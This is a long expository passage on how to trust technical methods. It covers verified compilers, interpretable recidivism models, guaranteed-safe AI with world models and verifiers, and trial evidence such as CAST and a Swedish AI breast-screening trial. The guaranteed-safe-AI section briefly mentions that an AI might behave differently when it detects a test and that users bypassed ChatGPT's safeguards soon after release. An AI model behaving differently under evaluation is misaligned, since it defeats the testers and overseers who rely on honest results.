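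This is still the best direct comparison between proof and ordinary practice, but it isn't a controlled experiment. CompCert handled less of the language and optimised less aggressively, so it had fewer chances to go wrong. Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yang and colleagues found that TCC, a small compiler with hardly any optimisation, was much buggier than GCC or LLVM. As with MYCIN, the persuasive evidence for an inspectable method came from outside testers.

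### What the proof leaves to trust

A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts that a proof takes for granted. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides these into formal models of things such as processors, components that nobody has modelled, and the tools that check the proofs. CompCert's known bugs fit this scheme. *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021) describes later bugs. CompCert printed a rarely used instruction in the wrong order, and its formal description of two other instructions omitted that they overwrite stored values.

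The proof checker can also be wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) report in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* that people have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the program that checks CompCert's proof. They give sensible reasons for thinking such a bug is very unlikely to let through a bad optimisation that testing would also miss, but this is a judgement rather than another proof.

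Some verification projects knowingly rely on measured reliability. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that verifies C code but relies on Clang, an unverified compiler built on LLVM, partly because Clang is well tested.

The nuclear industry provides an example of how engineers combine the two kinds of evidence. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the engineering company Framatome makes computer systems that can shut down a reactor. Engineers draw the control logic as a diagram of standard blocks, and a program turns the diagram into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that the C contains every block and connection and runs the blocks in a permissible order. CompCert translates the C only after these checks.

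Berard and Kreckel still expect engineers to test the complete system. In their view, the proofs let engineers trust that simulations and mathematical checks of the diagram also apply to the program in the reactor, and make later changes easier to justify. They also found a way to nearly double the speed of one part of the program while reducing the amount of unproved code, so making a program checkable doesn't always make it slower.

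### Rudin's argument for readable models

Inspection has a different purpose when programs assess people, because no proof can establish that a prediction about a person's future is right. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gave the best-known argument for inspection in such cases in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues for inherently interpretable models, whose actual workings a person can follow, such as short lists of rules.

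Rudin objects to the common practice of training a black box and then making a simpler model to explain its answers. The explanation can't match the black box everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

Her main example is recidivism, which means committing further crimes. Courts in several American states have used COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk from as many as 130 or so pieces of information, using a formula its owner keeps secret. Rudin and her colleagues used records from Broward County, Florida, to find a short list of rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for

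- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences,
- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On those records, it and COMPAS were each right about two-thirds of the time.

A defendant can check every fact the list uses, and a lawyer can object that it treats young men more harshly than young women. COMPAS is much harder to challenge. Rudin cites the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whose parole board turned him down after a high COMPAS score. He found a wrong answer in the information behind the score but could not show how much it had mattered.

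Rudin argues that a readable model need not be less accurate, though many researchers assume it must be, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age and number of convictions. When many models fit such data about equally well, there is a good chance that a simple one is among them. She adds that readability can improve accuracy, because people who can read a model notice and correct mistakes in the data.

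The Florida result supports Rudin on recidivism, but it may also show how little anyone can predict from those records. Her case is weaker for pictures, where a single pixel means nothing. Her group has built readable networks that identify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, with little loss of accuracy. Nobody has a readable equivalent of a large language model. She would tell the hospital official choosing between a dozen rules and an opaque network to look for a readable network before accepting that those are the only two options.

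### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspecting what surrounds an AI system that nobody can read, while leaving the system itself opaque. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that tests cannot justify enough confidence in powerful AI, because a tester may miss a serious failure and a system might behave differently when it detects a test. ChatGPT's developers had it evaluated for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

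They also point to engineering history. By their figures, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the rate is now below 0.4% per decade. They credit deeper theoretical understanding, but better materials and inspection must have helped too, so the comparison can't show how much theory contributed.

A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For a self-driving car, it covers the road, the weather, the car's sensors and what other people might do. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, such as never hitting a pedestrian in the conditions the model covers. The verifier is a program that produces either a proof that the car meets the specification or a reliable upper limit on the probability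 that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right. While the car drives, monitors check that the model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

Under this approach, people should be able to examine the world model and the specification, but they don't need to understand the AI, or even the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can be enough to check a formal proof, and people need to understand only those lines.

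The guarantee is only as good as the world model. In a simple example from the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose ε is one in a million and a car makes ten decisions a second. It makes 100,000 decisions in less than three hours, and the guarantee for that period is only about 90%. The car may be much safer than that, since an error in the model need not cause an accident, but the proof doesn't show that it is.

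Since 2024, the verifier has advanced most. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that AI would take over the specialised work of writing formal proofs, and by 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs of major theorems. Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate the probability that another system's proposed action will do harm. Such an estimate could be used to block dangerous actions, but it is weaker than a proof.

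World models are further behind. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and a simplified symbolic version that a program can verify. It cites early results in which researchers measured the error introduced by the simplification, but it presents the combined system as a goal. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that accurate prediction alone does not make a world model safe. An error in an observation or in the system's memory can lead to an unsafe decision and persist when the model is updated.

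### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, published on the forum LessWrong in August 2024, argues that the difficulty is more basic. A proof is about symbols, so it can give certainty about a program, which is made of symbols, but it applies to a physical system only as far as the model matches that system. Dickson thinks the threats people care about most involve human bodies and societies, which are too complex to model in the necessary detail. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions. A machine also can't simply carry a proof of its own safety, because parts wear out and people tamper with them, so somebody has to keep inspecting it.

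Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building a machine that makes DNA to order but provably cannot make certain pathogens. This looks achievable if the machine only has to refuse every sequence on a list and its hardware is secure. Proving that it will never make anything harmful would be harder, because the proof would need a model of what any possible sequence could do in a human body.

The 2024 paper anticipates part of this criticism. Its world models can include uncertainty and allow for every way a person might behave instead of predicting one. Allowing for every behaviour makes the guarantee stronger but the system less useful, since a car that assumes any pedestrian may step out at any moment could hardly move in a city. The paper also argues that an AI able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a safety guarantee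 must cover everything the system might do, whereas a harmful plan has to work only once. Dickson's argument is the stronger one for open-ended systems, though his objections matter much less for a reactor's control logic.

The paper's most convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. A team that trusts its test results assumes that future conditions will resemble the tests. A written world model at least lets others inspect its assumptions.

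### Proving the wrong thing

Even with a perfect proof and an accurate model, the specification may not express what people want. Parnas argued in 1985 that if someone wrote a formal specification for missile defence, there would be no way to prove that software meeting it would do what people expected. He also doubted that proofs could handle large programs, because those he had seen covered well under 500 lines. Later work has answered that doubt with proofs for far longer programs such as CompCert. The specification problem remains, because no proof can connect a formal statement to an intention that nobody has written down.

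An accident in September 1993 shows how this can happen. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its designers had specified that the computer should allow the spoilers, the wing panels that help an aircraft stop, to be raised only when it detected either enough weight on both main landing-gear legs or wheels turning fast enough. This was meant to prevent anyone from raising them in flight. The aircraft came down on one leg first and its wheels slid on the water, so for about nine seconds on the runway it met neither condition. It ran off the end, and two people died. The crew had landed too fast, but the software had done what its specification required.

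Specifications for judgements about people are even harder to write. Rudin's rules predict arrests because courts have records of arrests, but an arrest depends on where the police look as well as on what a person does. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy like this can match people's intentions in normal conditions but stop matching them once a capable system optimises for it. They grade specifications on an eight-level scale. Nobody knows how to write one at the highest level, which would be a complete account of everything humans might want in every context.

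One proposal is to avoid some of the difficulty by specifying the behaviour of a whole system. Nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but engineers can define how far a car must stay from one. The hard part is then building the world model, which has to account for how often the camera fails to detect someone.

People who favour inspection can accept all this and still prefer a written specification. The A320's landing rule was written down, so investigators could find it and engineers could argue about a better one. If a network had learned to detect when an aircraft has landed, they would have had no written rule to correct.

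## The case for judging a method by its measured performance

Engineers can correct a written rule once they know it is wrong, but they usually find that out from how the system performs. Some statisticians, doctors and philosophers therefore judge a method mainly by its performance, and they put little trust in even a good explanation until it has passed tests on new cases.

### Breiman's two cultures

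Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. Both picture nature as a box that turns inputs, such as today's weather, into an output, such as tomorrow's smog. Members of the data-modelling culture, by his estimate 98% of the profession, start by assuming a formula for what happens inside the box. A common one is

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + random noise

Members of the data modeling culture use the data to estimate a coefficient for each input, and then read each coefficient as a fact about how that input is related to the output. Members of the algorithmic culture treat the process that links the inputs to the output as unknown. They look for any procedure that predicts the output well, and measure its errors on data they kept aside while building it.

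Leo Breiman formed his views during 13 years as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know which of thousands of compounds contained chlorine, and had too few chemists to examine them all. Breiman had records of 30,000 compounds whose structure was known. He used 25,000 of them to build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and tested it on the other 5,000. It was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. His team also built a formula to forecast ozone in Los Angeles, using five years of data, but it failed when they tested it on the next two years because it gave too many false alarms.

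Breiman objected that data modellers' conclusions describe the model, and describe nature only if the model closely resembles it. He cited a study of university salaries that accounted for 25 other measures and found a statistically significant effect of gender. People accepted this as strong evidence of discrimination, though the whole analysis had focused on the model and not on the problem. The usual checks were also weak. When Breiman simulated data with seven inputs, standard tests did not reject a straight-line formula until the true relationship was extremely curved.

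Many different formulas may fit the same data about equally well. If a statistician has 30 possible inputs and wants the best five, there are about 140,000 sets to choose from. Many of these sets usually produce formulas with errors within 1% of the lowest, and each leads to a different conclusion about which inputs matter. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same events.

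Rudin reaches the opposite conclusion from the same fact and advises looking for a readable model among the competing models. Both can be right. A readable model is easier to check, but its readability is not evidence that nature works the way the model does.

Breiman was willing to give up readability for accuracy. He gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which takes a vote among perhaps 100 trees, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. On a letter-recognition test, the error rate fell from 12.4% with one tree to 3.4% with a forest. On a set of diabetes records it fell only from 25.3% to 24.2%, so a doctor who preferred the readable tree would have lost very little accuracy. Breiman advised people to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the method works.

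### The replies by Cox and Efron

In one of the replies the journal printed, David Cox, who had invented one of the standard data models that Breiman criticised, accepted that a black box is sometimes the better choice, such as for forecasting floods in real time, where the next case is much like the earlier ones. But people often want predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data. Cox asked what would happen to cancer rates in the United States if doctors used 10% fewer X-rays. There are no test data from a country that has already made that change, so a forecaster needs some understanding of how X-rays cause cancer.

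Bradley Efron agreed that the post office needs only a program that reads addresses correctly, but he wrote that most statistical surveys are ultimately meant to identify causes. For him, the whole point of science is to open black boxes and build better ones. He also doubted that comparisons of accuracy are as objective as they look. New methods always seem better than old ones, partly because it is easy to pick favourable examples and to put less effort into tuning the old method.

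Twenty years later, the statistician Robert Kass wrote in *The Two Cultures* that he still thought Breiman had mistaken one part of science for the whole. Kass also thought Breiman had held statistical models to a standard they could never meet, that of representing well-established mechanisms.

Breiman was right about tasks like reading handwriting, where algorithmic methods became dominant. Cox's objection still holds, because a test on held-out data supports a method only for cases that arise in the same way as that data. It gives little evidence about what will happen when people change something.

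### London's argument from medicine

Doctors can use a randomised trial to measure a treatment's effect without knowing how the treatment works. Researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo (a dummy pill), so the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. If their results differ so much that luck is an unlikely explanation, the treatment probably caused the difference.

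In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque AI in medicine on the grounds that a method should be judged by its measured performance. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 papers on whether such systems must be explainable. It found no consensus and identified London as the leading figure among those who put accuracy first.

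London starts from a difference between medicine and structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the causes that matter, such as the loads and the strength of the materials. Medicine is much less complete. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but it was 1971 before John Vane showed how it relieves pain, by blocking the production of substances called prostaglandins. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers still cannot fully explain why it works. A slight overdose is poisonous, so doctors keep patients safe by regularly measuring the lithium in their blood. (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that neural networks, too, are probably too complex for a neat mechanical explanation.)

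Medical theories have also been poor guides to treatment. London notes that about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, though their developers had reasons to expect success. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treating breast cancer removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it because they believed that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that patients did as well with less drastic operations.

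London concludes that where causes are poorly understood, careful tests deserve more weight than explanations. He calls a general preference for simpler but less accurate models "a lethal prejudice", because the extra mistakes harm patients. He also wants more evidence than a good score on one set of data. He says developers should state exactly which task a system is for, test it on data from varied settings, compare it with normal care in trials that measure results that matter to patients, and keep checking it in use. London also warns doctors not to treat a prediction as advice about causes. They might make that mistake with a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk only because hospitals gave them extra care.

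### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case of a plausible mechanism misleading doctors involves drugs for heart attack survivors. A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the heart may then produce extra beats, contracting before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping properly. Patients with many extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors inferred that drugs that suppressed the beats would save lives. According to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed these drugs without evidence that they reduced sudden death.

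The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that inference with three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine. The patients had all had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only those in whom a drug suppressed the extra beats. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, so the drugs had already done what the theory required in every patient in the comparison.

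The researchers stopped testing encainide and flecainide in 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the group sizes, and Debra Echt and colleagues published the final death count in 1991.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
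| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

About 8.3% of patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% on placebo, which is roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Researchers continued the trial of moricizine until 1991, when they stopped it too because of deaths soon after patients began taking the drug.

Much of the reasoning behind the drugs was sound. Extra beats do predict sudden death, and the drugs do suppress them. But doctors wrongly assumed that suppressing the beats would prevent the deaths. The drugs slow the heart's electrical signals, and in damaged muscle this can set off worse rhythms than the ones the drugs suppress. Doctors could have checked every step they had written down without discovering this effect, because none of the steps included it.

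Philosophers often use the trial to argue that statistical evidence is better than reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that Bennett Holman disputes this lesson because he sees the episode as a case of massive bias from the drug companies' financial interests. This is a fair objection to blaming mechanistic reasoning for the whole disaster, but it does not weaken the case for trials, since a trial exposed the mistake.

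Doctors still studied mechanisms afterwards. The result led cardiologists to draw up a more detailed account of how each of 22 drugs acts on the heart. They also had to decide which patients the result applied to. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they applied it too broadly by avoiding flecainide in people with kinds of heart disease the trial had not covered. Some of those patients got other drugs instead, and *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* points out that these also have serious side effects. A trial measures what happened to its own patients, so to decide who else resembles them, doctors need some idea of why the treatment helped or harmed.

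### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

Researchers have tested an opaque AI system in much the way London recommends. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half had their scans read this way. For the other half, the AI system gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of these scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

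Researchers cannot immediately tell how many cancers a screening program missed, but they can later count the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last row is the number found at screening divided by the total, so for the AI group it is 338 / (338 + 82). False alarms were no more common with AI, and earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

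Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer to nearly a fifth more. The researchers designed the trial mainly to test whether the AI process was appreciably worse by this measure, and concluded that it was not.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore needs careful interpretation. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval before the next one. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may help. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died. It is good evidence that this program can save radiologists a lot of work without making screening worse, but weaker evidence that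 it makes women healthier, and reading the program's weights would not have settled either point.

### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers faced the same problem with computer simulations, such as those used to forecast the climate. No one could follow every step of a simulation in a lifetime, so if people had to check the steps before believing a result, they could never believe one. Durán and Formanek (2018) developed computational reliabilism as an answer in *Grounds for trust*.

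Durán and Formanek build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. One of his examples is an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but a reliable machine that made a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow. Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist is similarly justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable.

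Goldman did not require people to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do expect scientists to give reasons for trusting the checks they use, and they describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation. Scientists verify a simulation by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing the results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis. They build several different models of the same thing and see whether the models agree.
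- A history of successes and failures. They know which techniques have worked before, and on what kinds of problem.
- Expert knowledge. Specialists choose the assumptions and judge whether a result falls in a believable range.

Two simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy illustrate robustness. One represented individual people and the contacts between them, and the other treated the population as groups linked by travel. Their predictions of the epidemic's peak were close in time, but the second predicted that the epidemic would reach 5 to 10% more of the population. The researchers explained that this was because the second model left out most of the detail about who meets whom. A scientist can therefore trust the predicted timing more than the predicted size. But agreement is weaker evidence when models share an assumption, and these two started from the same initial conditions.

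Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation the strongest of these sources and expert knowledge usually the weakest, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They give experts more weight in climate science, because there is too little data for thorough validation. Every check needs its own justification, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

This standard is more demanding than a test score. It also depends partly on understanding how a method works, because verification compares a program with equations that somebody wrote down and understands. A neural network that reads mammograms has no such equations. Durán and Formanek say their account could extend to other uses of computers if suitable checks exist, and Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied it to medical AI.

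### Duede's objection

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, doubts that any familiar reason for trust applies to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The first reason he considers is the networks' record on test data. Networks with equal scores can behave very differently in use, and because the networks are opaque, scientists cannot tell which will fail. Extreme cases are also much more common in many kinds of real data than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test may include too few of them.

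People used mercury thermometers and litmus paper long before they could explain them, and perhaps scientists could trust a network in the same way. One difference is that heat makes mercury expand whatever anyone believes about it, and people can rely on this once they know the conditions in which it happens steadily. A network's answer depends instead on a formula learned from data. A simulation also depends on formulas, but its designers know which principles they put in and when those principles hold, while nobody knows this about what a network has learned.

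Duede also thinks a network is unlike an expert. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still accept the theorem because a respected mathematician proved it. This is reasonable because other mathematicians can check the proof. If a network has reasons for its answers, no one can examine them in that way.

Duede thinks that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that philosophers need a new account of why, possibly one based on experiments on the networks themselves.

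His doubt about test records is the most serious part of this argument. The comparison with instruments matters less than he suggests. A manufacturer can test a thermometer across its whole range, but no one can do that for an image classifier. Nobody knows the network's limits, and that would still be a problem if philosophers decided that a network is a kind of instrument.

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) discuss the use of machine learning to turn sparse radio telescope data into pictures of black holes. They argue that scientists should trust an opaque method there only if other methods provide independent checks, and that with such checks there is little need to explain the method itself. They also worry that scientists would train some of these systems on simulations of hot gas around a black hole without fully understanding why those simulations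 succeed or fail for the one at the centre of our galaxy. Explaining the network would not correct errors it had learned from the simulations.

### The double-standard argument

People who defend opaque systems often point out that nobody can read a doctor's brain either. In a 2019 paper, John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether society applies a double standard when it demands more transparency from algorithms than from people. They observed that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up explanations afterwards.

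In a well-known experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and almost all denied that position could have affected it.

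Human judgement is also far from perfect. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) cites a US National Academies estimate that diagnostic errors contribute to about 10% of patient deaths. London adds that researchers can measure and improve a program more easily than a doctor's intuition. They can test a program on 10,000 old scans overnight, whereas few radiologists have ever been tested this way.

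The argument works well against anyone who would ban a system merely because it is opaque, but it does not prove that an opaque program and an opaque doctor are equally safe. A colleague can ask a doctor what would change the diagnosis, and often learns something useful even if the answer is incomplete. Doctors also make different mistakes from one another, so a second opinion can catch some of them. If 500 hospitals install the same program, they all get the same blind spots. A consistent standard would require testing people and programs on the same cases and examining how their errors combine.

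### The value of interpretability to doctors

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that opaque systems could greatly benefit patients, but reject London's conclusion that doctors should generally prefer accuracy to interpretability. A program's answer helps a patient only if someone acts on it sensibly, so an accurate program that doctors misunderstand or ignore may do less good than a cruder one they understand.

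Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is more common among experts, people who have seen the program make a mistake, and users who find it opaque. Doctors may also want different things from a program. In one study, some pathologists wanted it to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas to examine and did not mind if it was often wrong. Hatherley and colleagues add that choosing between accuracy and readability may be unnecessary if Rudin is right about readable models.

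Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. If opacity makes doctors ignore good advice, the effect will appear in a trial that compares patients' health but not in a test of the program alone. The Swedish researchers measured radiologists and the program together, so their figures include any reluctance to follow the program. London also asks for trials of this kind. Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy on a set of scans does not establish a benefit to patients, but they do not show that readable systems usually produce better results, which would also have to be tested.

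Chan argues that explanations have value that a trial of survival might miss, because patients have a right to ask why a doctor recommends a treatment and are more likely to keep taking it if they get an answer. Chan would still let doctors use an opaque system when they can confirm its suggestion themselves, as a writer does with a spellchecker, or when a patient has little to lose. A radiologist can often check a spot that the Swedish program has marked, but not a tumour it has left unmarked.

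### Drugs have a fixed composition and a defined use

Chan also thinks the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes it may not know how it acts on the brain, but does know the patient's diagnosis, who took part in the trials and how many improved. If the patient is much older than anyone in the trials, the doctor can take that into account. When an opaque program recommends a treatment, the doctor cannot tell whether the patient's age affected the recommendation.

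Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can compare a patient with the people in a program's training data, much as they do with participants in a drug trial. They add that an explanation would not guarantee good results elsewhere, because a program can give a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong answer. This is a good reply if developers publish who was in the data, but it is weaker when the important difference is something no one thought to record, such as a scanner's settings.

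A drug trial has another advantage over a trial of software. Every tablet contains the same substance, and the manufacturer cannot change it without the regulator's approval. People's bodies also work in broadly similar ways, so doctors have some reason to expect similar effects in another city. A program's performance can fall sharply at a different hospital in the same city, and its developer may replace it with a new version before a long trial ends. Regulators can partly address these problems by approving one version for one use and requiring new tests after a change.

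London would limit each system to tasks on which it has passed a test. That suits a program that only reads mammograms, but users may ask a general-purpose language model about anything from a rash to a tax return, and no trial could cover everything they will try. The limit would therefore rule out much of what people now ask language models to do.

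## The case that rules never suffice and experience fills the gap

No rule completely settles whether the patients in a trial are enough like those at another hospital, or whether a new version of a program needs fresh tests. Some sociologists and scholars of the professions argue that engineers and scientists make decisions like these all the time, even in work that looks strictly rule-governed, and that they need long experience to make them well.

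### Skills that people cannot put into words

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for skill or judgement that people have but cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of cyclists, who know how to keep their balance but usually can't say how, and may even believe a wrong explanation.

He thought much intellectual work was similar. Medical students can read lists of symptoms, but they have to learn to recognise a disease at the bedside, with a teacher. The British police had a file of 550 facial features, such as eyes and chins, from which a witness could assemble a likeness. The likeness was only one clue among others, though people can pick out a familiar face among millions at a glance.

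Polanyi argues that people rely on the details of a skill while attending to the whole. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball will miss. Analysis can still help, and Polanyi accepts that studies of movement identify some of the muscle actions in a skill. But learners then have to combine those actions, and a teacher's instructions always leave part of that work to them.

These examples show that people can do something reliably without being able to explain how they do it, but not that the knowledge could never be written down. Engineers have since built robots that ride bicycles. Cyclists also find out at once when they make a mistake, whereas people whose mistakes are slow to appear can gain years of experience without much skill.

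### Copying a laser

The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge among physicists. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows British laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser that worked at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure, electricity tends to arc through the gas instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 and announced its laser in 1970. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

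Collins visited seven British laboratories and later the five in North America that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The successful groups had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

Even visits often failed at first, because the hosts did not know which features mattered. One group received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very exact, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Another group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

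Some of the missing knowledge was secret rather than tacit. The laboratories were competing, and one scientist admitted to telling visitors the truth but not the whole truth. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had been first. Collins also accepts that someone might succeed from published sources, if only by reinventing the laser. But secrecy can't explain the hosts' own ignorance. One told Collins he had four contradictory theories of how the device worked.

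Western scientists took about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, which indicates how little energy a vibrating crystal loses. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

In the laser study, researchers who lacked the necessary skill soon found out, because their laser didn't work. Safety is harder to judge this way, because a machine can run for years with a dangerous fault.

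### Schön's dilemma of rigour or relevance

Donald Schön extended the argument to the professions. *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (Schön, 1983) describes technical rationality as the belief that professionals work rigorously when they solve problems by applying scientific theory and technique. Professional schools built their courses around this belief. Medical students, for example, spent their first two years on basic science and learned practical skills later, and teachers hardly regarded those skills as knowledge.

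This model requires a fixed aim, because nobody can calculate the best means to an end that people dispute. Schön thought practitioners often have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Engineers can calculate how to build a road once they know which road to build. Choosing the road involves money, geography and politics, and no theory combines them.

Professionals face a dilemma between rigour and relevance. They can keep to well-defined problems that suit their methods, though these are often not the ones that matter most to the public. Or they can take on the important, messy problems and rely on experience, trial and error, and intuition. Schön's answer was reflection-in-action, in which an experienced practitioner tries something, sees how the situation changes, and revises the definition of the problem as well as the solution. He thought people could do this rigorously.

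Dix (2010) objects that Schön separates academic knowledge from practice too sharply, and that Schön's own academic analysis of practice contradicts this separation. Kinsella (2007) attributes some of the popularity of Schön's theory in nursing and other health professions to its respect for practitioners' experience.

But experience can mislead professionals when they see only part of the result. Doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide could see their patients' extra heartbeats disappear, but only a trial revealed that the drugs increased deaths. Schön is persuasive about how professionals choose a problem, but he offers no comparable way to find out whether their intuitions are right.

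### The march of nines

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, applies this kind of argument to machines that must almost never fail. In *Rational Accidents* (2023), he argues that engineers cannot foresee every failure because their knowledge has limits. By this reasoning, airliners should be less safe than they are.

His essay *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* describes the difficulty as a "march of nines". Each extra nine in a reliability figure means the system may fail only a tenth as often.

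| Reliability | Average time between failures | The same time in continuous running |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 10,000 hours | 14 months |
| 99.999% | 100,000 hours | 11 years |
| 99.9999999% | 1 billion hours | 114,000 years |

To reach the first level by design, engineers need theories, tests and models that cover anything likely to happen within 10,000 hours. For the next level, they have to cover events ten times as rare, including combinations of weather, wear and inputs that perhaps nobody has seen. Eventually an event nobody thought of will matter more than all the events in the calculation.

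American regulators ask for the last level in each safety-critical system of an airliner. This is well within the range of ultra-high reliability, which means a failure rate below about one in ten million per hour. Nobody can run a test for 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and combine the results. If one part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a given period, and an independent backup has the same chance, the probability that both fail is

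0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001, or 1 in 100 million.

Multiplying failure probabilities is correct only if the failures are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives examples where they were not. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had considered losing all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. The backup ran the same software and shut down too.

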